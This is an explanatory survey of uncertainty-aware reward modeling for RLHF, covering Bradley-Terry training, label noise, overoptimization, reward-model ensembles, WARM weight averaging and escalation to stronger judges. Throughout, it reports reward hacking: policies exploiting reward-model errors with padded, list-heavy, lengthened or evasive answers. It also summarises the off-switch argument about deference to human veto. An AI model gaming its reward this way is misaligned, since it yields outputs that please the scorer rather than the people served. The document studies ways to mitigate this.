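# Uncertainty-aware reward modeling in frontier model training: the published evidence

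## Reward models, their errors, and what counts as allowing for uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers train it on people's judgments about which of two responses is better, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model only approximates people's judgments, so some of its scores are wrong, and a policy trained hard enough to score highly tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. In uncertainty-aware reward modeling, developers try to estimate how far each score can be trusted and use that estimate in training. This approach is easily confused with other precautions against bad scores, some of which don't involve estimating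 uncertainty.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

RLHF with deep neural networks goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The standard version for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs of a chosen and a rejected response and trained a reward model on the pairs. In the last step, the model trained to imitate the contractors,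 now called the policy, answered some 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. People labeled nothing in this step, so an error in the reward model passed straight into the policy.

Training the reward model relies on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, the loss on one pair is

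−log σ(r(x, y chosen) − r(x, y rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Had the labeler picked the other response, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the two scores much harder toward the opposite order. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

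An ordinary reward model outputs a single score per response. The 0.73 in the example is the predicted probability that labelers will choose the higher-scoring response, and it doesn't show how reliable that prediction is. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, defines an uncertainty-aware reward model as one that also gives a lower and an upper bound on each score. If the scores of 2 and 1 are each accurate to within 0.1, the probability lies between 0.69 and 0.77. If each is accurate only to within 1, the probability lies between 0.27 and 0.95, and the scores don't establish which response is better. An ordinary reward model outputs the same 2 and 1 in both cases.

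### Why the scores are wrong

One cause of error is a shortage of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. More data brings diminishing returns, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the improvement that a set of comparisons can support, and this limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by roughly 40%. Uncertainty that more data would reduce is called epistemic uncertainty.

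Label noise lies in the judgments themselves. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Ouyang and colleagues call this rate quite high, while *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on combining reward models, cites it as low. Both descriptions seem fair, since the task often has no settled answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier application of RLHF to text, reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent, because the outputs in many pairs were nearly equivalent. Labelers also get tired and may judge quality by length, bullet points or politeness.

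It is hard to tell from an agreement rate how much of a reward model's error is noise of this kind. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Even a perfect scorer, one that always picked the response most labelers prefer, would not reach 100%. If labelers agree with each other 72.6% of the time and their disagreement is spread evenly over all pairs, a perfect scorer would match a given labeler about 84% of the time. If instead they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match a given labeler at most about 73% of the time. The published figures are therefore compatible with a reward model having either almost nothing or a good deal left to learn.

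Developers commonly reduce several labelers' votes to one majority label. A response that won 51% of the votes then looks the same as one that won 99%, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Keeping the vote shares preserves more information, but the Bradley–Terry model can express a split vote only by moving the two scores closer together. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify this as a basic limitation. A 60–40 split gives a score difference of about 0.4 whether labelers picked almost at random between two nearly identical responses or held firm, opposed views about two very different ones.

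Training many reward models on the same data and comparing their forecasts can in principle separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If every model gives a pair a probability of 0.5, the models agree, so the uncertainty is all label noise. If half give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but most of the uncertainty is about which model is right. *RewardUQ* sets out the standard formula, in which the total variance of the label equals the variance of the forecasts across models plus the average variance within each forecast. The total is 0.25 in both cases, but in the first it is all noise, while in the second 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is noise. The distinction matters because collecting more labels should shrink the 0.16 but not the 0.09.

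Finally, the policy's responses drift from those in the reward model's training data, because the comparisons come from an earlier version of the policy and each round of reinforcement learning moves the current policy further from it. Ramé and colleagues note that reward models can become badly calibrated on unfamiliar responses and give them more extreme scores, which draws the policy further in the same direction. Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the drift directly, and Christiano and colleagues found that it kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, but it is expensive. Although OpenAI could repeat the labeling and training steps for InstructGPT, most of its comparisons came from the policies it had before reinforcement learning began.

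### Overoptimization

Training selects responses for high scores, so it also selects responses whose scores are too high by chance. These random errors would matter little if the policy's responses were a random sample. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. A response with score s then has an expected true quality of s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, the expected gain in true quality is half the gain in score.

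In this simple case, quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. In real training, quality can fall while the reward-model score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. It results from reward hacking, in which training exploits the reward model's errors, and it typically produces padded, flattering or oddly worded responses.

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues substituted a reward model for the humans. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined true quality and labeled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the experimenters then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with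 the highest score, it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from their starting distribution. The first term is the initial benefit of optimizing and the second is the growing cost of the scorer's errors, so quality peaks at d = α/2β and declines from there. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce such a decline. Errors that get worse as the policy leaves familiar ground could, which fits what is known about drift. The limitation of the experiment is that its gold standard was itself a reward model, and one that labeled every pair without noise, so the exact curve need not carry over to human judgments.

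### Three ways of allowing for error

A developer who expects the reward model to be wrong can do one of three rather different things about it.

The developer can measure the uncertainty of each score and act on it. A common design trains several reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree, for instance by subtracting λ times the variance from the mean score. With λ = 1, two responses that both average 2 would earn 1.9 and 0.5 if their variances were 0.1 and 1.5. The developer can also use the uncertainty to choose what to label next. Measuring and acting are both necessary, because measuring uncertainty doesn't change the policy unless the developer acts on it. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, distinguishes uncertainty as a diagnostic that someone reads afterwards from uncertainty as a signal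 that controls what a system does.

Alternatively, the developer can make the scorer more accurate without estimating where it remains inaccurate. This can be done with better data or with the method in *WARM*, which averages the parameters of several reward models into one. The averaged model may well be more reliable than any of the original models, but it still gives only one number per response, so the disagreement among the originals is lost. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up the distributional signal in exchange for robustness.

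A developer can also impose a fixed rule that limits the damage from bad scores. The best-known is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. Ouyang and colleagues used one for InstructGPT, expressly to mitigate overoptimization, but its coefficient did not depend on how reliable the reward model was on a given response. Meta used the same general type of rule for Llama 2, withholding credit for helpfulness when a separate safety score was too low.

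A method is uncertainty-aware in the strict sense only if it measures uncertainty and acts on it. If two responses have the same average score, but one is familiar to the reward model and the other's score is little more than a guess, a strictly uncertainty-aware method treats them differently for that reason. Other methods do not. A KL penalty is at best a rough substitute for measuring uncertainty. A policy far from its starting point is probably also far from the reward model's training data, but Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward at all, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially within a tight KL budget.

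The term "uncertainty-aware" describes a method and does not imply that it is better, since a fixed rule may outperform a poor estimate of uncertainty. It may also apply to only part of a system. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the clips on which the models' predictions varied most. This is uncertainty-aware data collection, though it made results worse in some tasks. The agents' reward, however, was a plain average of the predictions, which discarded the disagreement. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, and applied this same allowance for label noise to every comparison.

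### The off-switch argument

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a second reason for interest in uncertain objectives. Its robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or veto it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because a rational person vetoes the action only when it is bad. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value to the person, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that it weakens if the person chooses irrationally.

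The argument requires the acting system itself to be uncertain. In RLHF, any uncertainty estimate belongs to the reward model. The trainer subtracts any penalty for uncertainty from the score and then optimizes the policy for the result, which gives the policy no reason to defer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that RLHF even discourages uncertainty about a user's goals, because rewarding single responses discourages asking clarifying questions.

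### Grades of evidence

There are three grades of evidence on whether companies use any of these methods in the models they release, which is a separate question from whether the methods work.

The best evidence is stated use, where a developer says that it trained a particular released model in a particular way. The KL penalty in InstructGPT is an example. Such a statement doesn't by itself show that the developer trained its next model the same way.

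A weaker grade of evidence is a published method, where a developer's own researchers describe a technique without saying that a product relies on it. *WARM*, a Google DeepMind paper that reports experiments on summarization, is evidence of this grade when taken alone. Such a paper shows that the company had the technique and thought it worth publishing, but research groups publish many ideas that product teams never adopt. Only a statement from the developer about a specific model would move the method up a grade.

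The remaining grade is for technical reports with no mention of reward uncertainty. The developer may never have tried to account for it, may have tried and stopped, or may account for it but prefer not to say so.

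## Scoring with several reward models at once

The most common way to estimate how far a score can be trusted is to train several reward models and check whether they agree. In a prediction ensemble, each reward model scores the same response, and a fixed rule combines the scores into one reward. The method relies on the models making different mistakes, so that when one overrates a response, the others do not. Experiments have found that the models differ in some of their mistakes but share others, including overrating the padding and list-making typical of reward hacking.

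### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining scores. The first takes the mean. The second, which they call worst-case optimization, takes the minimum. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, is the variance penalty described earlier. It takes the mean minus λ times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5.

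| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.997 |
| B | 4.5, 3.0, 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.09 |
| C | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

B has a higher mean than A because its scores of 4.5 and 3.0 outweigh the 0.3. A wins under the other two, more cautious rules because the reward models give it similar scores. Choosing A avoids a bad answer if B's 4.5 is the mistake, but rejects a good one if the 0.3 is.

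Now suppose C is a bad answer with a feature that all three models overrate, such as a long bulleted list. Its scores have zero variance, so it gets no penalty and wins under every rule. No other way of combining the scores would help, because an excellent answer could have received the same three scores.

Real errors usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If each model's error has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, then averaging k models leaves an error variance of

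s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five reward models whose errors are uncorrelated leaves a fifth of a single model's error variance, s². With a correlation of 0.5, 60% remains, and with a correlation of 0.9, 92% remains. Adding more models never brings the share below the correlation, ρ. The expected disagreement among the models is s² × (1 − ρ), which shrinks as the correlation rises, so an ensemble of very similar models has a large error even though its members disagree little.

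### From choosing comparisons to lowering rewards

In their 2017 experiments on robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models. They trained each model on its own random sample of the human comparisons, drawn with replacement, so each sample lacked some comparisons that were in the others. When they used the models' disagreement to choose clips for people to compare, they drew ten candidate pairs for every pair they kept. They rescaled each model's output before averaging.

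The rescaling deals with a problem that affects every ensemble of this type. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, and with language models the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. Suppose one of three models scores every answer to a certain prompt five points lower than the other two do. The minimum will then nearly always come from that model, and the other two will have almost no influence. The offset doesn't change how the mean ranks the answers, since it lowers all their means equally. Their remedy is to add a small multiple of the squared sum of each pair's two scores to the training loss, which pulls the scores toward a common center. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that is often missed.

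Six years after the Atari experiments, Coste and colleagues described their work as the first study of ensembles as a way to limit overoptimization in RLHF for language models.

### Results with artificial preferences

Coste and colleagues, at Cambridge and University College London, followed Gao and colleagues in using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

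Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Christiano and colleagues had given each model a different sample of the data, but Coste and colleagues did not, because reward models trained on less data performed worse.

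They first tested best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance produced no overoptimization. Taking the mean produced some when the labels were noisy, as one would expect if a single badly wrong model can still pull up the average.

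Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, which lowered quality very little. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. The ensemble thus let the policy move further from its starting point before overoptimization began, which is useful even to a developer who plans to use a KL penalty anyway.

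The experimenters also tracked how much the five models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5 times when the reward was the mean, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. Training on the mean apparently steered the policy toward answers that some models overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this. Four models did noticeably better than three, while a fifth added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked.

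These results are strong, but the test conditions favored ensembles. Coste and colleagues added noise by flipping labels at random, whereas human labelers err in patterns, such as favoring longer answers, that every member of an ensemble can learn. Their largest reward model was small by current standards. They also never retrained the reward models on the policy's new answers, so they did not test whether ensembles would help as much with retraining.

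### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, used human preference data and reached a less favorable conclusion. They mainly asked how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each of these models five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing faithful summaries of news articles.

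The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 sampled answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Accuracy on familiar data was therefore a poor predictor of how the models would behave once optimization began.

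For the Reddit task, the experimenters built ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter reward models and used the mean score to choose among sampled summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the policy without selection. It rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used for selection, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members came from five different pretraining runs.

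Their explanation is that many scoring functions fit the preference data equally well but differ on unfamiliar answers, and which one a reward model learns depends partly on the representations it acquired in pretraining. Reward models that share a pretraining run start from the same representations, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The experiments support this. When one reward model chose the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run scored its choice higher than models from other runs did, and the gap did not disappear at larger sizes. The pretraining runs used different random seeds, and because none completed a full pass through the text corpus, they also trained on different text.

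Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the combination rules. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This seems inconsistent with Coste and colleagues, who found that the mean was the weakest rule under noise. The size of the reward models may explain some of the difference, because on the Reddit task the more cautious rules did slightly better at the smaller sizes, where individual models are less reliable. A developer with large reward models and reasonably clean labels would probably gain more from making the ensemble diverse than from choosing a cautious rule.

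Reinforcement learning still led to reward hacking. Quality, as scored by the larger reward model, fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs. But the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was checking. PaLM 2, a language model prompted to act as a separate judge, found more hacking than the larger reward model had. An evaluator can evidently share an ensemble's errors, just as the ensemble's members share errors with each other.

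The experimenters then looked for specific changes in the policy's answers. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. When the reward was for faithfulness to the article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, as with answer C.

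Ensembles miss such errors because disagreement between reward models is informative mainly near the training data. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so every model could learn to associate length with quality. This does little harm for summaries of ordinary length. But reinforcement learning produces summaries far longer than any in the data, and the models all extrapolate in the same direction, giving these summaries similarly high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and they suggest seeking methods that directly measure how far an answer is from the preference data.

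### How large the penalty should be

The three combination rules look like separate rules of thumb, but Hahami and colleagues derive all of them from one formula. Imagine an adversary who can replace the ensemble's scores for an answer with a less favorable distribution of scores, but must pay for the change. The price is β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The lowest total of average score and price that the adversary can reach is

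−β × log(average of e^(−score/β)).

A developer who wants protection from this adversary uses that number as the reward. When β is very large, the adversary makes almost no changes, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, almost nothing limits the changes, and the formula gives the minimum. For values in between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The approximation is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

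For answer B, the variance penalty approximates the full formula much better at β = 1 than at β = 0.25. With β = 1 (λ = 0.5), the full formula gives 1.32 and the variance penalty gives 1.09. With β = 0.25 (λ = 2), the full formula gives 0.57 and the variance penalty gives −3.44. The lowest of the three scores was 0.3, so no model's score supports a reward that low. A heavy variance penalty can therefore be more pessimistic than taking the minimum score, even though it is often presented as the milder rule.

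Hahami and colleagues propose using the coefficient of the ordinary KL penalty as β, so that developers don't have to tune λ. This seems doubtful as a practical default. At the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, but they report using values of 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation doesn't require the two coefficients to be equal, but if the coefficients differ, developers again have a parameter to tune.

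Small ensembles also estimate the variance imprecisely. For normally distributed scores, the typical relative error of the estimate is √(2/(k − 1)), where k is the number of models, or about 71% with five models and 100% with three. The penalty on any one answer is therefore rough, although some of this error should average out over the many answers in a training run.

The derivation also shows that penalizing uncertainty is a choice. When Hahami and colleagues start from Bayesian inference with no adversary, they get the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the reward. The justification for a penalty is the expectation that training will exploit the reward model's errors. That expectation is well supported for RLHF, but the paper is theoretical, and its illustration uses ten hypothetical scores instead of a trained model.

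### Comparing cheaper estimates

Most recent work avoids training several complete reward models. *RewardUQ* compares four designs that need less compute. One keeps a single language model fixed and trains several small scoring networks on top of it. Another trains several low-rank adapters, which are small sets of parameters added throughout the model. The other two designs each use a single scorer. One randomly disables parts of the model on each pass, and the other computes a statistical margin of error for its scoring layer.

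The researchers started with either general-purpose Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested the adapters and the random disabling only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, to limit the computation required. After training on one of three preference datasets, each model predicted which answers were preferred in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Confident predictions raised the model's score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong. A prediction counted as confident if the ranges for the two answers did not overlap.

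The single scoring layer with a computed margin of error performed best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. Model size and starting point mattered most. The designs that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model was already a reward model. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

The comparison does not include policy training, so it doesn't show which estimate would best prevent overoptimization. It also leaves out ensembles whose members come from different pretraining runs, the kind that performed best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. In the design that needs the least compute, the small networks all take the same fixed representation of an answer as input. If that representation leads to high scores for long answers, the networks will tend to agree on those scores.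 Good calibration on a benchmark of ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how these estimates would behave on the strange answers that reinforcement learning produces.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can also use a reward model's uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Georgia Tech and Amazon, pairs an 8-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. The small model scores most answers, and the large one handles only the cases the small one is unsure about.

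Their reward model compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. Separate scores include an arbitrary constant, so high variance across an ensemble may reflect real uncertainty or only a difference between equivalent scales. They chose direct comparison because it has no such constant. They also used one model instead of an ensemble, and estimated its uncertainty from how far a pair of answers lies from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues had called for this type of measure, which can in principle flag an unfamiliar answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate.

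During training, the policy writes four answers to each prompt and the reward model compares every pair. If the uncertainty for a pair is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges which answer is better or declares a tie. Each answer's reward is its average margin over the other three. The threshold applies only to epistemic uncertainty, on the reasoning that a stronger judge can make up for missing training data but can't settle a question on which people disagree.

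On RewardBench, the small model alone was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 91.6%, closing 86% of the gap between the two models, while sending the same number of random pairs gave 89.1%. On RM-Bench, a harder test built around misleading differences in style, sending the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random pairs. The uncertainty estimate clearly identified pairs that the small model got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge these pairs, but the whole RewardBench run still took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 seconds when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair.

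The effect on trained policies was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. The policy won 28.1% of the time when the small reward model did all the scoring, and 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs. Sending DeepSeek-R1 a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5%. Differences this small may be partly chance, since sending it 6.4% of pairs at random gave only 26.5%, less than not using it. There is therefore good evidence that escalation corrects comparisons, but only suggestive evidence that it trains better policies.

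### Mixed rewards in open training reports

All of these are research experiments. The Google study, for instance, presents a method but does not state that Google uses it. Several open reports from 2026 describe how developers compute rewards. The closest thing to an ensemble in them is a mixture of different kinds of scorer.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gives the clearest account of combining reward models. For general conversation and writing, the developers use rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models together. Rules are precise, but they cover only what a programmer can specify. Outcome reward models, which are trained to score finished responses, are efficient and give steady scores, but the model being trained exploits them more easily. Generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment,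 are harder to exploit but less consistent. The developers blend the three so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. The report describes no penalty for disagreement among them.

A mixture like this is not an uncertainty estimate, because its parts measure different things. The members of a prediction ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so when they disagree at least one of them must be wrong. If a rule confirms that a poem has fourteen lines and a generative judge finds the poem dull, both can be right, and the gap between their scores reveals nothing about how reliable either one is. To obtain an uncertainty estimate, the developers would need several scorers for the same criterion and a reward that depends on how far those scorers differ. (Running one judge several times is another option, though it measures only that judge's own inconsistency.)

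Fixed weights can also hide a disagreement that matters. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A language model grades each prediction from 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives it 0 or 25. The developers weight the grade and the check 9 to 1, and regard the check as an anchor against reward hacking. If the combined reward is a weighted average, a prediction with a perfect grade that fails the check gets 22.5, while one with a grade of 22 that passes gets 22.3. The first prediction gets the higher reward, even though its failed check might lead a developer to suspect that it fooled the language model.

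Other systems assign different scorers to different tasks. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), programs check logic, code and instruction following, a model checks answers in science and mathematics, and a generative reward model compares other responses with a fixed reference. The generative reward model applies what the developers call a confidence score penalty, but this is meant to keep responses from growing too long. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a router that sends each attempt at a task to rules, to a language model with a rubric, or to both. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the attempt instead. This resembles the escalation that Xu and colleagues tested, except that it is triggered by a software failure rather than by doubt about a score.

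These four reports show that developers can use several scorers for reasons unrelated to estimating uncertainty, so a mention of multiple reward models in a technical report is not by itself evidence of a prediction ensemble. Four reports are too few to show that prediction ensembles are absent from frontier training.

### What ensembles cost

A developer might avoid ensembles because they need more memory. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 140 gigabytes, so five take up 700. Five models would need nine processors with 80 gigabytes each, while a single model needs two.

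The extra computation is significant but not prohibitive. By a common rule of thumb, running a token through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If each reward model is as large as the policy, then writing, scoring and learning from each token takes about ten operations per parameter with one reward model and eighteen with five, an increase of 80%. WARM avoids this increase because its averaged model scores each response only once.

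Generative reward models make the problem worse because they write out their reasoning one token at a time. *AgentOmnia* identifies computing generative rewards as a primary bottleneck in training, even without an ensemble. Using five such judges would multiply that computation.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. In the last stage of training *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than ten specialist models act as teachers for a single student. The developers keep the teachers' weights in shared storage and load them when needed, and say the system can handle teachers with trillions of parameters. These teachers provide outputs for the student to imitate and do not form a reward ensemble, but a developer with this kind of infrastructure could presumably run five reward models.

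Making the ensemble diverse may be the more serious expense. Coste and colleagues consider ensembles relatively cheap because they only require fine-tuning several copies of an existing model. That is true when the copies come from one pretraining run, but in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, such an ensemble improved the win rate on Reddit summaries by only two points. The better ensemble required five separate pretraining runs. This was affordable for models of up to 3 billion parameters, but for a reward model built on a frontier system it would mean repeating one of the most expensive steps in the process.

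## Averaging the weights of several reward models

A developer can get some of the benefit of an ensemble while running only one reward model by averaging several models' weights (their parameters) instead of their scores. Ramé and colleagues introduced this method for reward models as WARM (weight averaged reward models), and Google DeepMind later stated that it had used the method to train Gemma 3, a released model.

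### How WARM works

The procedure has three stages. In the first, every reward model starts from the same pretrained language model, a small version of Google's PaLM that the experimenters fine-tuned for 12,000 steps to write summaries of Reddit posts. They then added a scoring layer and trained only that layer. All the reward models began with this same scoring layer because a random one would have distorted the pretrained representations early in training and made the models diverge.

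In the second stage, the experimenters trained M reward models on the same preference data, with the comparisons in a different order for each run. Each run used a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001 and a dropout rate (the share of the network disabled at random during training) of 5% or 10%. Some runs started from earlier checkpoints of the summary-writing model, saved after 8,000 or 10,000 steps.

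The third stage averages the results. If φᵢ is the full list of parameters in reward model i, the averaged model is

φ = (1/M) Σ φᵢ.

A parameter with the values 0.30, 0.36 and 0.24 in three reward models has the value 0.30 in the averaged one.

Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons between summaries from other policies, so "M = 6" means the average of the six most accurate. Averaging may require little extra training, because developers often train several reward models anyway to find good settings, then discard all but the best. They also tried averaging checkpoints from a single run, which requires even less training, but this improved accuracy less because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones too similar to each other.

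### When weights can be averaged

Averaging the weights of two networks that were trained separately from scratch usually produces a bad network, even if both originals are good. One reason is that a network's internal units can swap places without changing its output. For example, a network with two internal units, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, can return its input x by computing relu(x) − relu(−x), where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A second network with the same units in the opposite order also returns x. But the first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 in one network and both −1 in the other, and the second unit's are the reverse. Every weight averages to 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

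Copies of one pretrained model largely avoid this problem because each unit starts with the same role in every copy, and a short fine-tuning run rarely changes that role much.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) provides a test of whether two networks can be combined. The test measures the error along the straight line from one network's parameters to the other's. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two endpoints. If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. Ramé and colleagues use a similar condition for reward models. A model made by taking a weighted average of two reward models' parameters must be at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. If the two models are right 76.0% and 76.4% of the time, the model halfway between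 them must be right at least 76.2% of the time.

The reward models met this condition whether the two runs differed in data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint. The gains over the individual models were small, since nearly all accuracies in this test lay between 75.8% and 76.5%. Networks trained from scratch do not generally meet the condition, even when they start from the same random values.

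The reward models must share a starting point, which limits how different they can be. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the best ensembles combined reward models from separate pretraining runs, which weight averaging cannot do. The models have to differ enough to make different mistakes but stay close enough to average, so Ramé and colleagues kept their learning rates within a mild range.

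### Averaging weights and averaging scores

For some reward models, the two kinds of averaging give identical results. Suppose the language model is frozen and turns each response into a fixed list of features, f. Reward model i computes its score as φᵢ · f, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Then

(1/M) Σ (φᵢ · f) = ((1/M) Σ φᵢ) · f.

The left side is the mean score of an ensemble, and the right side is the score from the averaged model. The two sides are equal for every response, so any difference between the two methods must come from nonlinearity.

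Real reward models are nonlinear partly because training changes the features as well as the weights on them. In the simplest case, model i detects one feature with strength fᵢ and gives it weight wᵢ, for a score of wᵢfᵢ. With two such models, the ensemble's mean score exceeds the averaged model's score by

(w₁ − w₂)(f₁ − f₂)/4.

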